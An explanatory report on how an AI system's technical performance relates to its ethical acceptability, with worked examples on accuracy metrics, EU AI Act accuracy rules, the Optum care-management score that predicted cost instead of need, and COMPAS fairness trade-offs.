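# Technical Performance and Ethical Acceptability of AI Systems

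## What technical performance and ethical acceptability mean

Technical performance is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the task its developers built it for, measured on chosen metrics and data. Ethical acceptability is whether building and using the system is justified, given its effects on people and their rights. Engineers usually establish performance by testing a system against known answers. Philosophers of technology have studied acceptability for decades, largely in relation to nuclear power, chemical plants and medical experiments. The same question now arises for software that scores welfare applicants, ranks posts, answers searches, recognises faces or chats with the public.

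Technical performance and ethical acceptability are easy to confuse because a good test result looks like a neutral fact in a system's favour. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) object that technical and legal debates often present accuracy as objective and purely technical. They argue that value judgements enter before there is a result to report.

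### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose 100,000 people photograph a mole, and 200 of them have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The base rate, which is the share of a group that actually has the property a model is meant to detect, is then 0.2%. Using the photographs, a hypothetical detector flags 180 of the 200 people with melanoma and wrongly flags 4,990 people without it.

| | Has melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
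|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 180 true positives (TP) | 4,990 false positives (FP) | 5,170 |
| Detector does not flag | 20 false negatives (FN) | 94,810 true negatives (TN) | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 94,990 / 100,000 = 95.0%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 5,170 = 3.5%.
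- Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%.
- False positive rate, the share of people without the disease whom the detector wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 4,990 / 99,800 = 5%.

The detector is right in 95% of all cases but in only 3.5% of the cases it flags as melanoma. Its precision is low because melanoma is rare here, so the 5% of healthy people it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of melanoma patients it catches. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five had melanoma, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would reach a precision of about 82%.

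A program that always answers "no" would be right about all 99,800 healthy people, so its accuracy would be 99.8%, almost five points better than the detector's, but its recall would be zero. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise this possibility about a real skin cancer app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". The news headline they cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which sounds more like the share of all-clears that are correct. At this base rate, the always-no program would score 99.8% on that measure too.

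The effect does not depend on extreme rarity. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* gives the example of a cancer that 1% of people have and a test that catches every case but also flags 2% of healthy people. The test is wrong for 1.98% of all people, while always answering "no" is wrong for 1%.

Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and scores need a further check. A score is calibrated if 30% of the people who receive a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. To test this, an evaluator groups people into bands by score and compares the predicted share in each band with the actual one. Good calibration can still mislead, because a model that gives everyone in the example a risk of 0.2% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell sick people from healthy ones. AUROC measures that ability. It is the chance that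 a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and this model would get 0.5, the same as guessing. Calibration can also conflict with equal error rates across groups, a problem best known from criminal risk scores.

### Four choices behind a performance figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who work in law and computing at Maastricht and Tübingen, identify four choices in any performance evaluation that are both technical and ethical. They use melanoma detection as their running example.

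Someone has to choose the metrics. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and precision ignores missed melanomas. One remedy is to multiply each missed case by a factor U that states how much worse it is than a false alarm. In the table above, the detector's penalty is then 4,990 + 20U and the always-no program's is 200U, so the detector has the lower penalty only if U is above about 28. Anyone who prefers the detector based on errors alone must therefore think that missing a melanoma is at least about 28 times as bad as worrying a healthy person. That is probably an easy judgement for a cancer, but it would be much harder in fraud detection, where a false alarm can fall on an innocent person. The factor also rests on the contested assumption, as the paper points out, that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on one scale.

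Other metrics implicitly weigh missed cases against false alarms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers among the sick and the share among the healthy, which gives the detector 92.5% and the always-no program 50%. Because there are 499 healthy people for every sick one, one missed melanoma lowers the score as much as 499 false alarms, a ratio that no doctor or patient chose.

Evaluators with several metrics must also decide how to balance them. The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, with a parameter β that shifts the weight towards recall:

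F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The detector scores 0.07 with β = 1, 0.15 with β = 2, and 0.72 with β = 10. An auditor who sees only the score would struggle to work out how the developer weighed missed cancers against false alarms. A plain weighted sum is easier to interpret. Reporting precision and recall separately is the most transparent option, but someone then has to set a minimum for each.

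A test score is useful only to the extent that the test resembles the conditions of use. But a random test sample of 1,000 people from the population above would contain about two melanomas, too few to measure recall meaningfully. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties the same in the training and test data, but the result depends on which properties they choose. For example, a test set with the right proportions by sex and by ethnicity can still misrepresent black women and hide poor performance on them. The type of camera may matter too. If one patient supplies several images, splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of how the model will do on new patients, but it makes it harder to balance the properties of the images.

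Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and measuring how much the score varies. This helps them account for chance variation, but they can't use it to learn about people who are missing from the data.

The last choice is the acceptance threshold, the level of performance at which a model is good enough to use. A threshold based on human performance depends on whether the comparison is with the average dermatologist or the best one. The system's role also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. An AI system that replaced the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but one that only supplemented the general practitioner could be useful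 at a lower level of performance. A system whose decisions patients cannot contest might have to do better than the humans it replaces. Where there is no earlier procedure to compare with, developers have to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

The analysis is persuasive within its scope, but it deliberately assumes a task with known right answers and leaves aside earlier decisions that matter a great deal for ethics, including how developers define the system's purpose. A model's target is the quantity that its developers train it to predict or increase. The target is often a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designers care about. A team can make all four choices carefully and still have the wrong target, or a task that nobody should carry out.

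### What "appropriate" accuracy means in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes these choices a legal matter. Its accuracy provision (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics. These requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

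Accuracy in Article 15 is broader than the formula above. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the proposed law for relying on a metric that can hide a fatal rate of missed cancers. The Commission has since asked the European standards bodies to read "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform its designed task, and has told them not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. This definition is close to technical performance in general. Under it, a program that never finds a melanoma would be unlikely to satisfy Article 15, however high its statistical accuracy.

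The Act gives no minimum figure. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines the state of the art by technical capability and accepted good practice at a given time, so the required level can rise as technology improves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the documentation rules as also requiring providers to justify their choice of metrics and report accuracy for particular groups of people.

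More detail is coming, but perhaps not the kind that would settle hard cases. The German standards institute DIN lists a European accuracy standard in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project that began in August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to include a limit on how many melanomas a detector may miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect such standards to regulate procedure and leave the value judgements to providers, and eventually to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk, but leave guidance on meeting the requirements for later.

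For high-risk systems, the Act requires accuracy along with other duties such as risk management and human oversight, so adequate performance is legally necessary but not enough. These duties determine what a provider may sell, but whether a use is right is a separate question, which a law can get wrong.

### Acceptability and acceptance

Ethical acceptability differs from social acceptance, which is whether people tolerate or approve of a system. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) makes a similar distinction, treating acceptance as a fact about a community and acceptability as a judgment that requires reflection on the moral issues a technology raises.

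Taebi's examples show that people may accept a technology without it being ethically acceptable. In Louisiana, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that it would enrich uranium and carry radiological risks. It consulted communities farther away and passed over those closest to the proposed sites. The communities nominated sites, but their agreement is weak evidence that the plant was justified. Money can also distort consent. If willingness were the only test for a shared international store for nuclear waste, Taebi argues, waste would tend to move from richer countries to poorer ones, which have more reason to take payment. Future generations, who would live with the store for longest, cannot be asked for their consent.

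Better consultation helps with some of this, but apparently not all of it. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that turned wastewater into drinking water, concluded that even an ideal participation strategy does not ensure ethical acceptability.

The most detailed picture of how acceptable people find AI comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 589 people in the United States about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each person saw 12 of them, marked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated was letting an AI decide on launching nuclear weapons, at 1.31, and the highest-rated was thanking an AI assistant, at 6.01.

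The researchers then predicted the average rating of each application from its five qualities, using a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people were weighing more than those two qualities. However, someone who dislikes an application may tick every bad quality on the list, which could inflate the 91.4% figure. The researchers therefore gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who found an application acceptable and those who did not. This lowered the figure to 46.6%, which is still substantial. Both figures are for average ratings, and differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

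Accuracy is not one of the five qualities, though performance presumably affects how risky or beneficial a system seems. The survey uses "acceptability" to mean what this report calls social acceptance. Respondents on average accepted an organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24 out of 7), but whether that would be right depends on whether such a system has interests, which a poll can't establish. People with more experience of AI were also somewhat more accepting. If that is partly habit, acceptance could grow without any change in the moral case.

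Ignoring public opinion for that reason would be a mistake. Taebi holds that people have a right to know about the risks that others impose on them, that a democracy should take account of differing values, and that those affected often know things about their situation that experts miss. Opinions are therefore evidence, though some are better evidence than others. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, notes that whether a risk is voluntary and who bears it are legitimate ethical concerns, while a preference for familiar risks may be irrational. Of the concerns in the survey, dishonesty and lost accountability fit easily among the legitimate ones, but unnaturalness is harder to classify.

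### What acceptability requires

Philosophers have not agreed on a single test of acceptable risk, and Van de Poel lists several competing ones. Under one, a risk is acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Another requires the voluntary and informed consent of the person exposed. Others require a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, or rule out risks that give one party arbitrary power over another's safe options.

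A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an insurer runs the melanoma detector on holiday photographs that its customers have posted online, and is free to raise the premiums of anyone the detector flags. If the insurer also warned those people, some would get treatment in time, so the use might pass the first test. But it would fail the test of consent, and the insurer's freedom to act on the flags looks like arbitrary power. The counts in the table could be the same as before, so the detector's acceptability can change without any change in its performance.

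Van de Poel examines "maximising expected choiceworthiness", a well-known proposal for combining such tests into a score, as the F-score combines precision and recall. A decision-maker rates each option under each moral theory, multiplies each rating by their degree of belief in the theory, and adds up the results. In an illustration about pandemic lockdowns, with weights of 0.3 for utilitarianism, 0.5 for a social justice theory and 0.2 for libertarianism, a full lockdown gets 31 points, and a partial lockdown and no lockdown get 26 each. Van de Poel rejects the method because it assumes that different theories share a common scale, and because it produces a decision that nobody can justify to the public by giving the moral reasons behind it. The proposed alternative is deliberation that aims at reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between judgements about particular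 cases, general principles and moral theories until they fit together. Taebi favours a version that includes the views of the people affected. Deliberation is slower and may not end in agreement, but it produces reasons that others can examine.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) offers a more practical list, treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Individual consent, the usual safeguard in medicine, works badly for such experiments because developers often cannot identify everyone who will be affected, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. The framework instead derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. One condition, that it is reasonable to expect social benefits, clearly depends on how well the technology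 works. Many others do not, so increasing a system's recall would not satisfy them. For example, people must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, a democratically legitimate body must approve it, and the burdens must fall fairly. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has applied the framework to AI at work.

### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

High technical performance could be sufficient for ethical acceptability, necessary for it, both, or neither. It is sufficient if every system that performs well is acceptable to use, so a single system that performs well but is wrong to use would refute this claim. It is necessary if every acceptable system performs well, which a single acceptable system that performs badly would refute. Even if high performance is neither sufficient nor necessary, performance could still be a strong reason for or against using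 a system.

The claim that high technical performance is necessary for ethical acceptability fails if it covers every system, since a program that writes bad poems for its owner's amusement performs poorly but wrongs nobody. The claim is much more plausible where people rely on a system's output or suffer from its errors. Even there, "high" has to mean good enough for the role, since a tool that supplements a general practitioner can be worth having without performing as well as a dermatologist.

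The sufficiency claim is the more contested one, and it depends on keeping the meaning of performance fixed. If "the task" is expanded to include consent, fairness and every other moral requirement, the claim becomes true by definition and uninformative. Performance therefore has to mean success at the task as the developers specified it. With this definition, the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* gives a direct reason to doubt the claim: an action can be discriminatory because of its effect on a protected group, even when it rests on conclusive and well-founded evidence.

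On a rival view, every ethical failure is an engineering failure, and there would be nothing to object to if engineers had specified the right target, collected the right data and tested for the right effects. A related idea appears on the Council of Europe page, which describes unethical algorithms as "malfunctioning software artefacts".

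## A health risk score that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. Its developers built it to predict medical spending, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. But it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Changing what the model predicted removed most of the measured gap between the two groups. This case is some of the best evidence for the view that every ethical failure is an engineering failure.

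### The programme and the score

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems ration it. Ideally they would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems usually assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they try to predict which patients those will be.

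*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The study does not name the score's maker, but *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

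The score used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received more information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

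Predicting cost was reasonable because sicker people usually receive more care, insurance claims record spending precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The study covered insured patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were White. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its target and the patients' later records, which outside researchers can rarely get for commercial software. They could therefore compare the scores with patients' later costs and illnesses.

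The score was well calibrated to cost for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

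Both results can be true because spending depends on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Black patients in the study generated $1,801 less spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

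Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four will both cost $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, and an evaluator comparing the scores with the bills finds no error. If the programme accepts everyone predicted to cost at least $6,000, it accepts White patients with three conditions but turns away Black patients with three. Greater accuracy in predicting cost would not remove this disparity. The model can produce it without any data on race, because past bills and procedures already reflect who tends to receive less care.

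Black patients were heavily under-represented relative to their health, but a simple headcount could have hidden this too, because they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of a repaired score's effect, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance.

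Optum replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost" but that the study's conclusions were misleading. In the statement Morse quotes, Optum said that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

The hospital's enrolment records partly test this defence. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%. Human review at this hospital therefore seems to have corrected little of the gap, although administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the records cannot isolate the effect of doctors' judgement.

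### Training the model on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of them used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

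| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Every model was reasonably good at finding patients with high values on the other models' targets, but the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The model that found the most illness was the worst at finding high-cost patients, so the industry's usual accuracy test would have ranked it last.

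The maker repeated the main analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the disparity. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

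That is a large improvement from one change, though the test somewhat favoured the new score because it used chronic conditions as the measure, which are close to what the model was now partly trained to predict. The test also did not measure whether any patient became healthier. When the study came out, the company and the researchers were still working to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

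Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists poor care and barriers to access among the reasons illness is missing from medical data. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) write that a diabetes model trained only on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care, and that using blood tests would reduce the problem. The repaired score may still understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor.

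### When extra information makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model's target is a flawed proxy, an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the outcome that matters. Developers can therefore make a model worse by giving it all the data they have, which they often do on the assumption that useful inputs improve its predictions and useless ones do no harm.

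An invented example shows how. A programme has 100 places for 400 patients, who fall into four groups of 100:

| Recorded conditions | Distance from clinic | Average cost next year | Seriously ill next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Near | $10,000 | 20 |
| Three | Far | $6,000 | 40 |
| One | Near | $5,000 | 5 |
| One | Far | $1,000 | 10 |

Patients who live far from the clinic cost less because they visit it less often. They are also sicker than other patients with the same number of diagnoses, because more of their illnesses go undiagnosed.

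A model that predicts cost from recorded conditions alone estimates $8,000 for everyone with three conditions and $3,000 for everyone with one. The 200 patients with three conditions all have the same estimate, so the programme picks 100 of them at random and reaches about 30 of those who will become seriously ill.

If developers add distance as an input, the model predicts the average cost of every group exactly. But all the places now go to patients with three conditions who live nearby, and the programme reaches only 20 of the seriously ill. The fault lies in predicting cost, not in using distance. A model trained on the same two inputs to predict serious illness would choose the patients with three conditions who live far away, and the programme would reach 40 of the seriously ill.

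As a general rule, developers should leave out an additional input if, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Let X be the existing inputs, Z the added one, Y the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. For models that are linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a lower mean squared error on Y if the average of Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero or has the opposite sign to the average of Cov(Y′, Z | X). The danger comes from proxy errors that follow a pattern, since extra inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise.

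Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the care-management case, using a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

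The rule is hard to apply because developers usually cannot observe the true outcome, which is why they used a proxy. They can measure the true outcome in a small group, or check whether their choice of inputs holds up under a range of plausible assumptions. Either way, they need to understand how the proxy came about, which they cannot learn from a model's accuracy on the proxy.

### How far this was an engineering problem

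The case is good evidence that an AI system can perform well technically and still be ethically unacceptable. The developers chose cost as the target and the model predicted it well, but using the score to decide who needed care was unfair to sick Black patients.

A defender of the engineering view can answer that the developers chose the wrong target. The repair supports this answer, since it required a new target but no new statistical technique. Coots and colleagues similarly conclude that this kind of bias can be fixed and prevented in at least some circumstances. They contrast correcting it with popular remedies such as forcing equal selection rates across groups, which can harm members of every group if the groups' actual risks differ.

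However, better engineering helped only after someone had asked what the score was for. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would never have revealed the fault. Deciding what the score was for was partly a value judgement, because the programme had more than one purpose. If the aim was to save money, predicting cost is easier to defend, though avoidable cost would probably have been a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and do not reduce costs overall. If the aim was to help the sickest patients, the target should have been a measure of health. The repaired index combined health and cost, and no one can decide from data alone how much weight to give each.

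The detailed findings come from one algorithm at one hospital, and the main comparison covers only Black and White patients. The maker's national analysis makes it unlikely that the basic disparity was unique to that hospital, but the results on doctors' decisions and the three retrained models come only from there. The study also does not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

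### Detecting bad proxies, and changes in practice

Researchers have since developed ways to catch a bad proxy before a system goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes one, which estimates how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. If two groups with the same label differ a lot on this measure, the label may mean something different for each.

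They applied the method to 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, with the same three candidate targets. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Among those labelled high-risk by chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A small sample was therefore enough to support choosing the health target, but the method cannot identify the cause of a difference and can only compare targets that somebody has already thought of and recorded.

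Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict. The evaluator recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome, so that different base rates do not distort the comparison, and then compares the prediction errors person by person. On law school data, the test showed that an admissions model predicted grades and bar exam results better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. Such a result is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. If it persists with more data, Coston advises developers to re-examine the prediction task before they train further models. The test works only if the evaluator names the unwanted outcome. For the care-management score, that would have been cost, which the industry was trying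 to predict.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness adjustments made after a proxy is chosen cannot fix a wrong target, and that current governance frameworks leave the choice of proxy largely unexamined. It also claims that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost model. That may be true of a check on whether cost measures the use of care, but it seems too harsh on validity checks in general, because the 2019 study in effect tested cost as a measure of need and found that it failed.

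Medical practice has changed more in response to a different problem, the use of race as an input to clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from such tools. Removing race would not have fixed the care-management score, which never used it.

A more relevant 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use these tools. Organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology, in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, reported that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made future enforcement less clear. HHS (2026) announced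 that the rule's core protections remained in effect after a federal court ruling on its gender-identity provisions. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, and urges hospital leaders to audit tools for inequity before buying them.

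## Criminal risk scores and conflicting measures of fairness

Developers could fix much of the health score's unfairness by giving it a new target, but no similar fix would settle the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. COMPAS treats Black and White defendants about equally by one measure of fairness and very differently by another. Researchers have since proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both measures when the two groups have different base rates.

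### What COMPAS predicts and how courts use it

Northpointe, now called equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. A separate part of the assessment covers needs such as housing and treatment for substance abuse. COMPAS does not use race as an input. Critics have described it as a model with 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these are needs items that do not affect the risk scores.

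Courts use the scores at several stages. Broward County, Florida, uses them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Wisconsin chose COMPAS as its statewide corrections tool in 2012, and judges there also saw the scores in the reports they read before sentencing.

COMPAS is only moderately accurate. In a test by the news organisation ProPublica, it ranked the risk of random pairs of defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study found 68%, slightly below the 70% that the company describes as typically satisfactory. COMPAS is therefore a weak example of high technical performance, but the conflict it brought to light also applies to much more accurate risk scores.

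### The dispute over Broward County

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe's COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes how reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then matched the pretrial scores to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk.

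| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| Recall | 72.0% (1,369 of 1,901) | 52.3% (505 of 966) |
| Precision | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. It had rated 48% of the White defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did.

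Northpointe replied that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants went on to reoffend. Other researchers defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had a similar chance of reoffending regardless of race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-examined the Broward County data and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), another reanalysis, also detected no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods. It suggests that factors outside the score, possibly including housing and employment, affect reoffending over time.

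Several technical objections to ProPublica's analysis matter less than they first seemed to. Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates even at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low. Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures in the table are therefore probably too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive rates.

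### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates follow from arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. Then pN people will reoffend, and the score correctly flags recall × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives:

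False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with precision and recall both at 0.6:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
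| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more people who would reoffend, so more of its members are flagged, including more who are flagged wrongly. It also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

Equalising the false positive rates means letting either recall or precision differ between the groups. Lowering group A's rate to 17% while keeping precision at 60% would reduce its recall to about 26%, so the score would miss 371 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that the same adjustment to COMPAS would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. If recall stayed at 60% instead, group A would need a precision of 78%, making a flag stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group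 B. Chouldechova thinks that letting precision differ may sometimes be the best option, and notes that courts could do this by setting a different cutoff for each group.

A more accurate score would reduce the harm but not the relative inequality. If precision and recall both rose to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% for group A and 4.3% for group B. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6, but people in group A who would not reoffend would still be 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

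Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores themselves, without any cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

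A score can meet all three in only two cases. One is equal base rates, where giving everyone the base rate as their score would work, though it would tell a judge nothing about individuals. The other is perfect prediction, where everyone gets a score of either 0% or 100% and every score is right. (Whether a perfect score would be acceptable is a separate matter.)

If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score among people who will reoffend and y is the average among those who will not, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. When x is less than 1, this gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x), so if x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. When x equals 1, y must be 0, which means prediction is perfect.

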